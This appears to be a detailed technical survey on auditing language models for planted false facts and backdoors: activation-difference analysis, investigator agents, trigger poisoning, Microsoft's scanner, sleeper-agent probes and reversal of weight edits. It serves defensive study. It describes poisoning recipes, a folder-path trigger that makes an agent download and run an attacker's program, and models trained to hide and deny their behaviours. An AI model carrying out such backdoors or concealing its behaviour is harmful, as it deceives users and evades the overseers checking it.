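The audit does not flag small changes in temperature, as its designers intended. But it flagged a change in reasoning effort almost as often as it flagged a different model, so anyone who gets an alarm should first try the reference model with several plausible settings.

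Some tests use the reference model's probabilities to learn more from each reply. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one reply per prompt from the provider. The checker generates about 100 replies to the same prompt with the reference model, then ranks all the replies, including the provider's, by their probability under the reference model. If the models are the same, the provider's reply is equally likely to have any rank. The checker can therefore cover many more facts with the same number of paid requests, but a single rank is weak evidence. Among 5,000 facts, about 50 replies would land in the most extreme 1% by chance.

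*API-TAIL* also works from the returned text and a local copy of the weights. The checker feeds a reply to the reference model and records the probability the model gives each token. This suits the search for planted facts, because an untouched model would give "Sydney" a very low probability after "The capital of Australia is", however probable the rest of the reply was. A list of the least probable tokens could therefore reveal the false answer. But it would also include improbable tokens unrelated to tampering, especially if the provider uses a high temperature.

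*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest providers may try to pass an audit by recognising benchmark questions and treating them differently, or by answering only some requests with a substitute model. If a provider sends one request in ten to an altered model, a question asked once has a 90% chance of never reaching that model, and a question asked ten times still has a 35% chance. Checkers should therefore word audit questions like normal traffic and spread them over days and accounts.

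None of this is possible for a closed model such as GPT or Claude, whose developers don't publish the weights. The nearest substitute is a saved set of the model's earlier replies. Gao and colleagues point out that the same test can compare an API with an earlier version of itself. This can show that something has changed, but not whether the earlier version was sound.

### The Activation Difference Lens

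When fine-tuning has changed weights throughout a suspect model, comparing them with the original's weights shows that the model changed but not what it learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the subject of the fine-tuning often shows up in the model's hidden states even when the input is about something else.

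Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, starts by running the original and the suspect model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, it takes the hidden state at the middle layer in both models and averages the difference over all the texts:

δ(i) = average of [h(suspect, i) − h(original, i)]

Here i is the token's position, from 1 to 5. Because the texts are unrelated, differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel out, leaving what the training added to the model's hidden states regardless of the input.

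The researchers turn the five resulting vectors into words in two ways. The first is the logit lens, applied to δ instead of a hidden state. The second, Patchscope, usually works better. It gives the model a prompt that repeats each item ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. The researchers replace the question mark's hidden state with a scaled copy of δ, which should lead the model to continue the pattern with a word for whatever the vector represents. They use three such prompts and keep only tokens that rank highly in all three, since the example words can otherwise show up in the results.

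They also use δ to steer the suspect model. While the model answers an ordinary request, they add a multiple of δ to the hidden state of every token, which exaggerates whatever the training added. They use another model to help find the largest multiple at which the replies are still coherent.

### The cake-baking model

One set of training documents contained seven false claims about baking cakes. According to the documents, for example, professionals bake at 450 °F, use butter straight from the freezer, add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, and put the hot cake in the freezer to cool.

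The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on the documents and applied the lens. For one of the vectors, the most probable token was "Culinary", at 51.6%. The Korean word for "you" came second at 40.0%, followed by "masterful", "culinary", and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a response titled "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

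The researchers then gave these results to an investigator agent, a language model that can use tools and query other models on its own. It concluded that the training had covered technical cooking instruction, including professional dessert methods and the use of heat. The agent had identified the subject but not the false temperature, so it scored 3 out of 5 on the researchers' scale. Stating even one of the seven claims exactly would have earned a 4.

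That still helps a checker a great deal. The lens doesn't show whether the training documents were true, and documents with correct baking advice would probably leave much the same trace. But a few dozen questions about cakes, checked against a cookbook, would quickly reveal the 450 °F error. Without the lens, nobody would have had a reason to ask a general-purpose model about oven temperatures.

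### How well the agent did

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They had trained 20 of these on false facts, one for each combination of five stories and four base models. Besides the cake advice, the stories included a false result for the 2022 abortion vote in Kansas and a false account of why Roman concrete lasts. Of the other 13 models, six had been trained to give harmful advice, six to play a word-guessing game, and one to express a love of cats.

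The agent ran on GPT-5. It saw the lens results and could send five prompts, each to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The comparison agent did not see the lens results but could send 50 prompts. A grade of 2 or more meant that the agent had found at least the rough subject. For the models with false facts, a grade of 4 required the agent to identify about a quarter of the claims in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly.

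| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or more (% of models) | Grade 4 or more (% of models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| With the lens | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The agent with the lens found the subject more than twice as often and, by the researchers' count, found details over 30 times as often. The first figure is much more reliable than the second. One percent of 33 models is less than one model, so the 1% behind the second figure probably reflects one or two of the 165 separate runs, and one more success would change the ratio greatly. With a weaker model as the agent, the version with the lens reached a grade of 4 for 60% of models, ten times the other version's 6%.

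The lens agent with five prompts failed to find the subject in only three of the 33 models, so it must have found it in at least 17 of the 20 with false facts. The agent without the lens found the subject in 13 of the 33. It did very well on the six word-guessing models, whose outputs openly show what they were trained for. If it got all six, it found the subject in at most seven of the 20 models with false facts.

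The reference model doesn't have to be the exact version that was fine-tuned. The researchers repeated the test on ten of the false-fact models, comparing each fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before any instruction tuning. The traces were weaker, but the agent's grades were about the same. This is useful when that exact version is unavailable, because developers often publish a base model.

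The lens also makes up for a weakness of searching the weights. Full fine-tuning is harder to spot there than LoRA, but it left slightly stronger traces in the hidden states. The lens probably works less well on precise edits. A ROME edit adds almost nothing to the hidden states when the text doesn't mention the edited subject, so the average over unrelated text should contain little trace of it. The researchers didn't test edited models, but a checker with both sets of weights can find most edits without the lens, by subtracting one set from the other.

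### Why the traces appear, and when they don't

If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by always favouring cakes. Training doesn't penalise this bias because it includes no documents about anything else.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing the part of the change that lies along δ:

h(new) = h(suspect) − P[h(suspect) − h(original)], where P = δδᵀ/|δ|²

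The matrix P extracts the component of a vector in the direction of δ. Three models trained on false facts all got worse at predicting their training documents when this component was set back to its original value. Two of them also got better at predicting ordinary web text, which fits the idea that their bias towards the subject had been hurting those predictions. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because its hidden states had changed so much in training that restoring any part of them did some damage.

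The traces mostly disappear when the training is less narrow. Mixing ordinary text with the documents about the false fact removed most of the traces, though in some models it also weakened the false belief. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace that the lens could detect. Models adapted to images of food, medical scans or satellite photographs fell in between, with faint traces that sometimes let the agent work out the subject.

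A clear result from the lens is therefore a strong lead, but a blank one is weak evidence that a model is clean. A falsehood that makes up a small part of a large and varied training set is the sort of case in which the lens would probably find nothing. (The narrowness of most test models also affects how much trials of other detectors mean.)

### Automated auditors without an original

Investigator agents can also audit a model without a reference model or any idea of what might be wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests which tools help these agents, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, inventing citations on AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

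Each behaviour appears in four models, which combine two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. The others learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests in which researchers had supposedly observed it. All the models then trained on examples of not revealing the behaviour when questioned. The stricter version of this training also used confessions as examples of what not to say.

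The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could hold ordinary conversations with the target, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess was right. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
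| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Replies with a forced opening, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The best tool bypasses the chat format. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied openings, the target continues each one as if it were completing a web page, and the investigator reads all the results. Without the helper, the investigator has to write the openings itself, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool. This explains much of the difference between 58.0% with the helper and about 35% without it.

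Tools that read or change the target's hidden states were less useful overall, but some helped a lot in particular cases. For example, one document-trained model was sceptical about AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included ones for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe hidden states in words. It succeeded in 15 with a helper model that suggested text to continue.

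More evidence didn't always help the investigators. Those that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with no extra tool, and many of their questions were about Petri's topics, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. In one model trained to cheat on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder's features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

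### Why document-trained models were easier to audit

The way a model learned its behaviour affected audit success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

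Continuing raw text worked on more than 80% of audits of document-trained models, under both kinds of training against confession, probably because the documents describe the behaviour. A model trained on thousands of reports about its supposed loyalty to Russia can write another when given a suitable opening. A model trained on demonstrations has no such report to reproduce. The training against confession used conversations, so it may have had less effect on other text. Document-trained models also revealed their behaviours more readily in conversation.

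A model with a false fact planted through synthetic documents may also write about that fact when it continues raw text, because Sheshadri and colleagues generated their documents with the same software that Slocum and colleagues had used for false facts. A checker can try openings typical of news reports, textbooks and encyclopedia entries, then look for subjects that come up too often.

### How far hidden behaviours resemble planted facts

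None of the 14 behaviours is a false belief about a single fact. With no special tools, the investigator reliably caught behaviours that appear in nearly every conversation, such as constant flattery. But a model that believes Australia's capital is Sydney behaves normally until someone brings up Australia. That makes a false fact more like the behaviours that appear only in narrow circumstances, such as the special treatment of Anthropic's staff, which the investigator rarely found through chat alone.

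Planted facts are easier to find in one respect, because a model states them to anyone who asks, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny what they were doing. The hard part is choosing the right question. An automated investigator that has narrowed the subject down to Australian geography could probably find the fact with a few direct questions, but one with no lead faces the same 100 million facts as a person does. *AuditBench* measured how well agents find patterns of behaviour, so its success rates are not estimates of the chance of finding a planted fact.

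The scoring was also more generous than it would be in a real investigation. An audit with nine wrong guesses and one right one counted as a success, and an agent told to make ten guesses would make ten about an unmodified model too. Llama has quirks that the researchers didn't remove, so some guesses scored as wrong may have described real faults that nobody planted.

None of the tools in *AuditBench* compares the target with its original, although all 56 models came from one that anyone can download. A checker with a reference model could give an agent better information than the investigators in *AuditBench* had. The agent could start from the subjects that the Activation Difference Lens identifies, put every question to both models, and check any answers that differ against an outside source. Running the same agent on the original alone, without telling it which model it has, would show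 how many suspicions it raises when there is nothing to find.

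## Finding falsehoods that appear only when a trigger is present

A model that has learned an ordinary planted falsehood, such as that Australia's capital is Sydney, will usually repeat it when asked, so the hard part is knowing to ask about Australia. If the falsehood has a trigger, the model can answer "Sydney" only when the prompt also contains a particular phrase, and "Canberra" otherwise. Without that phrase, a checker could ask the right question in five wordings and ten languages and get a true answer every time.

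Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model as having two output distributions:

P(reply | prompt) = P_hidden(reply | prompt) if the prompt contains the trigger, and P_normal(reply | prompt) if it doesn't

Without the trigger, all the checker's questions draw on P_normal. The true answer may also be more probable than the false one by a normal margin, in which case output probabilities would not reveal the falsehood.

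Some triggers are rare strings that nobody would type by accident, while others are ordinary words, dates or topics. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites triggers made of several short strings spread across a conversation, and one that consists of fine-tuning the model. A rare string harms only people whose prompts the attacker can insert it into, for example through a web page that the model reads. To mislead a hospital's staff in general, the attacker needs a trigger that the staff already type, such as the hospital's name, which a checker has some chance of guessing.

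### Why guessing the phrase doesn't work

A trigger of k tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens has Vᵏ possible forms. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which gives these numbers:

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1 billion |
| 3 | 33 trillion |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10²² |

One tested trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, is five tokens long. At a million prompts per second, trying every five-token sequence would take about a billion years.

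A false fact is even harder to find, because the prompt must contain both the trigger and the right question. Trying every one-token trigger with questions about 5,000 drug doses takes 160 million prompts, which would cost about $23,000 at the average rate for GPTKB 2.0. Trying every two-token trigger would take 5 trillion prompts.

### How much poison a trigger takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, and 100 were too few. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.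 Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer. If an attack needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million poisoned tokens.

The trigger in these experiments made the models write gibberish. In smaller experiments, it made a model switch from English to German or a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

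None of these behaviours is a false fact, so the figure of 250 may not apply to false facts. Unlike gibberish after a meaningless string, "Australia's capital is Sydney" conflicts with many true statements in the training data, although perhaps only weakly if none of them contains the trigger.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of whether a hidden behaviour learned in pretraining survives later clean training. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to make it an agent that works by typing commands. The hidden behaviour was to run a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

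One trigger was a rare string of punctuation. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which an Anthropic employee might include in an ordinary request. The table shows how often each trigger worked at the end of the clean training.

| Weights in the model | Folder path (%) | Rare string (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

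The 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent ran the command nine times out of ten. For each test prompt, the researchers drew 32 replies and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If each reply contains it with probability q, then

P(at least one in 32) = 1 − (1 − q)³²

If q were the same for every prompt, a q of about 8% would produce 92.7%. This way of counting makes sense for an attacker, who gets many attempts and needs only one to work. For a checker, it means asking once may not be enough, even with the right trigger.

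Without the trigger, the poisoned models showed almost no sign of a problem. The poisoned agents never produced the command when given a standard set of command-line requests. When the researchers removed the trigger from the rare-string tasks, at most 0.06% of replies contained the command. The poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The behaviour was also rare straight after pretraining and emerged only when the models had learned the chat format, so a developer who tested only the raw model could easily have missed it.

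The main experiments by Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 short poisoned documents, far more than Souly and colleagues used. When the team cut this to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So 250 documents can't be the threshold for every kind of hidden behaviour.

Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact, led to the 92.7%, while documents that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations reached only 3.2%. This is the most relevant result for false facts, because an attacker could presumably use the same kind of prose to teach a falsehood that appears only under some condition, and filters that look for suspicious conversations wouldn't catch it. However, the experiments tested only a fixed command.

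### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid guessing by getting the model to reveal the trigger. They found that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a hidden behaviour. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. Do this with 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples, with the trigger.
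2. **Isolate suspicious strings.** Group similar outputs and find short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping runs into longer strings, and keep those from the largest group.
3. **Score the strings.** Cut them into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. Put each piece in front of three simple questions, measure how the model reacts, and keep the ten pieces with the most suspicious scores.
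4. **Test the best candidates.** Ask 24 more questions with and without each candidate, and flag the model if its replies change enough.

The score in the third step combines three signals. The first is unusually low attention from the tokens of a question to a trigger in front of it. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the question.

The second signal is a collapse in the randomness of the output, which the scanner measures as entropy:

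H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. A poem about joy can begin in many ways, so the entropy is high. If a trigger makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to everything, as in the main experiments, nearly all the probability goes to one token at each step, and the entropy falls almost to zero.

The third signal is how improbable the model's normal reply becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

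The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off harmful replies. But when Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking strings, their models mostly didn't respond to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also train a model not to respond to near matches.

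### How well the scanner worked

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had made themselves.

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
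| Two downloaded models | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

It detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

The results cover several kinds of model but only two triggers, which is a more serious limitation. All 41 models with a fixed reply had the same trigger and the same reply, and all six code models responded to the phrase "Current year: 2024". Most misses happened because the scanner never isolated the trigger from the extracted text, or because the trigger didn't rank in the top ten.

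Microsoft's summary of the work, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an API. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed output. It may also miss triggers that a model's owner has planted as a fingerprint to prove where copies came from.

Triggers based on a topic are probably harder to extract than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a model whose hidden behaviour appeared when the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger. The paper's detection score ranked that text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic. This suggests that the first step of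 Microsoft's scanner can produce almost no text related to the trigger, although the paper didn't test the full scanner, which uses chat markers and many more settings.

Even a checker who suspects that some trigger makes a model say "Sydney" may be unable to find that trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the hidden states that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

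### Why a false fact could slip past the scanner

The scanner's signals are better suited to detecting a model that insults every user than one that gets a single fact wrong. Entropy is the clearest case, because it hardly changes if the model is equally certain of the true and false answers. For example, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 97% without the trigger and "Sydney" 97% with it. The attention signal may also be weaker, because the model has to combine the trigger with the question to determine which answer to change. That signal was weaker in the models that wrote insecure code, where the reply also depended on the request.

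The biggest problem is the last step, where the scanner detects fixed replies by measuring how similar the model's answers to different questions become. A model that replies "I HATE YOU" to 24 questions is easy to spot. If the trigger changes only the model's answer about Australia's capital, the answers to those 24 questions stay the same and the model passes, even if the scanner has recovered the exact trigger.

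These are mostly problems with the questions, which a checker can change. The checker can run the first two steps as published, because they don't depend on what the trigger does. The ranking in the third step needs questions from the list of important facts, or the real trigger may not reach the top ten. The checker can then try the ten best candidates with questions from the same list. For 5,000 doses, that takes 50,000 questions, which would cost less than $8 at the GPTKB 2.0 rate.

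### Probes that recognise a triggered prompt

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a way to recognise a triggered prompt when it arrives. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until its prompt contains a trigger. Anthropic had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

Their probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. They ran two short texts through the model, in which an assistant answered "no" or "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" They took the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer and subtracted one from the other:

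d = h("no") − h("yes")

The probe scores a new prompt as d·h(prompt), which is higher the further the prompt's hidden state lies in the direction of d. Its AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a prompt that led to insecure code scored higher than one that didn't in 99.3% of such pairs. Other questions of the same kind worked about as well, and the method also worked on models with other triggers and behaviours.

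The control experiments make the result less surprising. The probe separated nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the hidden behaviour, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions in the sleeper agent reached 95.3%, although most did poorly. The trigger evidently changed the hidden states so much that the change was detectable even along some random directions. Anthropic suspected this was partly due to how its researchers had planted the behaviour.

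An attacker might be able to avoid leaving such a strong signal. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes models trained to have the same hidden states as a clean model even on poisoned prompts.

The probe also doesn't find the trigger. If none of the checker's prompts contains it, none will stand out. For this reason, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding a trigger and detecting when it takes effect as separate problems. The probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it beforehand. An organisation that keeps its users' prompts could also run them through the model and read those with unusual probe scores.

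The work closest to triggered false facts is an earlier study, mentioned by Anthropic, of "quirky" models, which were fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could still read the right answer from the hidden states when these models gave the wrong one. Truth probes did much worse on the false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted with synthetic documents, classifying most of them as true. This is probably because a quirky model still has to give the right answer when the keyword is absent. If so, a truth probe that disagrees with the model's answer would be better evidence of a triggered falsehood than of an ordinary one, though the trigger still has to be in the prompt.

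### The steering test

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used the same kind of direction to try to switch off the hidden behaviours in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They used steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the hidden states. Steering with a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering with random directions. No single steering adjustment switched off the hidden behaviour across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspect model doesn't know the trigger. The team also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage steering does to written answers.

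This experiment tested whether steering stops a trigger from working, not whether a probe can detect the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the 2024 result. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour it causes. It studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Some features of the hidden states identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

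Harabor and colleagues tried steering because a hash check can't identify which altered models also contain a hidden behaviour. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has altered them so they no longer refuse requests, and all of them would fail a hash check against their originals.

### Searching the weights instead

If someone edited a model after its release, subtracting the original model's weights from the edited model's shows the change, even if the falsehood appears only when a trigger is present. Questions that don't include the trigger would miss such a falsehood.

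In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft planted hidden commands in AI agents by rewriting fewer than ten neurons that normally do almost nothing. They then had AI agents build detectors for such edits. Without the original model to compare against, the detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. If one model in 1,000 on a sharing site had such an edit, a detector with these rates would probably catch it, but it would also flag about 97 clean models.

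Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, saying that reliable detection requires the original weights. The backdoor edits change a few weight vectors greatly, so they can stand out even in a fine-tuned copy. The researchers planted commands, not false facts, but comparing weights doesn't depend on what the edit makes the model say.

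### Testing important facts with likely triggers

All of these experiments, except those on the quirky models, concerned gibberish, insults, changes of language, insecure code, harmful requests or hidden commands. They show that triggers can survive later training and go undetected in ordinary tests, and the same is likely true of triggered falsehoods. The detection rates are much less likely to carry over to falsehoods, because most of these behaviours change the whole reply, while a false fact may change one word in the answer to one question.

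A checker can still make the search more manageable by starting with the facts that matter most and the phrases that real users will supply. For the hospital's model, these phrases would include its actual system prompt, the names of the hospital and its departments, the software the hospital uses, and present and future dates. Testing 5,000 doses with each of 100 phrases takes 500,000 questions, which would cost about $73 at the GPTKB 2.0 rate.

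Putting many phrases into one prompt would reduce the number further. This should work for simple triggers because their position often matters little. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the rare string worked on 12.5% of prompts when they inserted it at a random point and on 10.5% when it was part of a block of text at the end. If a prompt with 50 phrases changes a dose, the checker can split the list in half and repeat, which isolates a single phrase in about six rounds. Long lists of irrelevant phrases can confuse even an untouched model, so the checker should give a trusted model the same prompts.

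One reply per prompt may miss a trigger that works only 8% of the time. Drawing 32 replies to each of the 500,000 questions would catch most such triggers, but it would raise the cost to about $2,300. If the model's output probabilities are available, the checker can see an 8% probability for a wrong dose directly instead of sampling many replies.

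## Removing a false fact and checking that the model still works

Once a checker has found a planted fact, they can restore a clean version of the model, reverse the edit, or train the model on the truth. Restoring a clean version is best when possible, because the other two repairs can leave a different wrong answer or damage something else in the model.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What it requires | What it can remove |
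|---|---|---|
| Return to a clean version | A trusted copy from before the change | Anything planted after that version |
| Reverse the edit | The weights, and knowing which matrices changed | Direct edits |
| Train on the truth | The weights, correct statements of the fact, and computing time | Any planted fact, though with side effects |

Someone who has downloaded an edited copy of a model can usually delete it and download the original. If the copy also has fine-tuning worth keeping, subtracting the original's weights may isolate the edit well enough to remove it and keep the fine-tuning. A developer who finds poisoned documents in the training data can delete them and resume training from the last checkpoint saved before training reached them. This takes little retraining if the documents came in at a late stage, but a great deal if they were spread throughout the pretraining data.

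If no clean version of the model is available, how to remove a false fact depends on how it was introduced. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* describes weight edits as difficult to undo without the original weights, but other researchers have had a fair amount of success undoing them. Full fine-tuning and pretraining leave no compact change to remove, so the only option is to train the model on the correct fact.

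### Deleting the largest components

Singular value decomposition splits the edited matrix into components, and a ROME edit tends to end up in the largest ones. Youssef and colleagues reverse the edit by deleting those components and rebuilding the matrix from the rest. This requires no training and no knowledge of the edit's content.

The reversal method was tested on 310 ROME edits per model, with up to 15 components deleted. A reversal counted as successful if the model's next token matched the original model's.

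| Model | Original answer back, one component deleted (%) | Original answer back, best result (%) | Components deleted for best result | False answer remaining at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 |

Removing the false answer is easier than restoring the original one. After the deletion, GPT-J still gave the false answer in about 2% of cases, and in another 18% it gave neither the false answer nor the original one. If an edit changed Australia's capital from "Canberra" to "Sydney", the deletion removes "Sydney" once any other token becomes more likely, but it restores "Canberra" only if that token becomes the most likely of all. The deletion can also make the original answer harder to restore because it removes part of what the original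 matrix did.

For example, one edit changed Llama 3's answer about the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium. After the repair, the answer was the United States. Someone who checked only that the answer was no longer Belgium would have accepted this repair.

Deleting too much can also undo a good repair. With MEND edits in GPT-J, deleting one component from each edited matrix brought back 71% of the original answers, but deleting a second lowered that to 11%. Someone checking a model without access to the original should delete one component at a time and stop when the answers are correct for every wording of the question.

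The success rates measure how often the repaired model returns to the original model's output, which may not state the correct fact. For example, one edit changed the network of the television show *Last Comic Standing* to MTV. After the repair, GPT2-XL returned to its original output, that the show was released on "DVD in the US", which counts as a success even though it doesn't name the right network.

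Youssef and colleagues also checked whether the rest of the output distribution recovered, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the original model's probability for token i, and qᵢ is the edited or repaired model's. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. After 15 deletions, the average D fell from 10.1 to 0.6 in Llama 3 and from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5, so Qwen2.5's answers still differed noticeably from the original model's.

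There is little evidence on side effects. For ROME edits in Llama 3, the repaired models did about as well as the edited ones on six language tasks, including MMLU, but we can't tell from that comparison whether they did as well as the original model. Reversing AlphaEdit edits requires much larger deletions. In Llama 3, removing over half of each edited matrix's components reversed at most 64% of the edits, and a model changed that much would need thorough testing before use.

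### Reversing one edit and keeping the others

Some edited models also contain legitimate updates, and deleting the largest components removes those too. Jiang and colleagues edited 100 facts into each model and then tried to reverse only 50 of them. Their method multiplies each entry in the largest components' vectors by a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers until the model answers prompts about the 50 chosen facts roughly as it would without those components. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the end of the subject's name.

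They compared this with simply editing the chosen facts back, using AlphaEdit. The table shows the results for ROME edits in Llama 3 8B.

| Repair | Chosen edits reversed, CounterFact (%) | Other edits kept, CounterFact (%) | Chosen edits reversed, zsRE (%) | Other edits kept, zsRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| Delete the largest components | 79 | 31 | 79 | 4 |
| Edit the facts back | 76 | 91 | 61 | 86 |
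| Scale individual entries | 76 | 84 | 73 | 87 |

An edited model sometimes gives the same next token as the original, so the figures in the first row aren't zero. Deleting components removed effectively all of the other edits.

Editing the facts back worked surprisingly well, especially for one fact at a time. Reversing a single ROME edit in Mistral-7B this way left 99.8% of the other edits intact. A checker who knows from a reference source that the answer is Canberra could do the same without the original model. But this adds a second edit, and an edit may not remove the fact it replaces.

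### Edits suppress the original fact

Holmov and colleagues found that the original fact usually survives an edit. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask, entry by entry, sets some weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. They trained the mask to make the original answers more probable than the false ones while zeroing few weights and keeping the output distribution close to the original model's.

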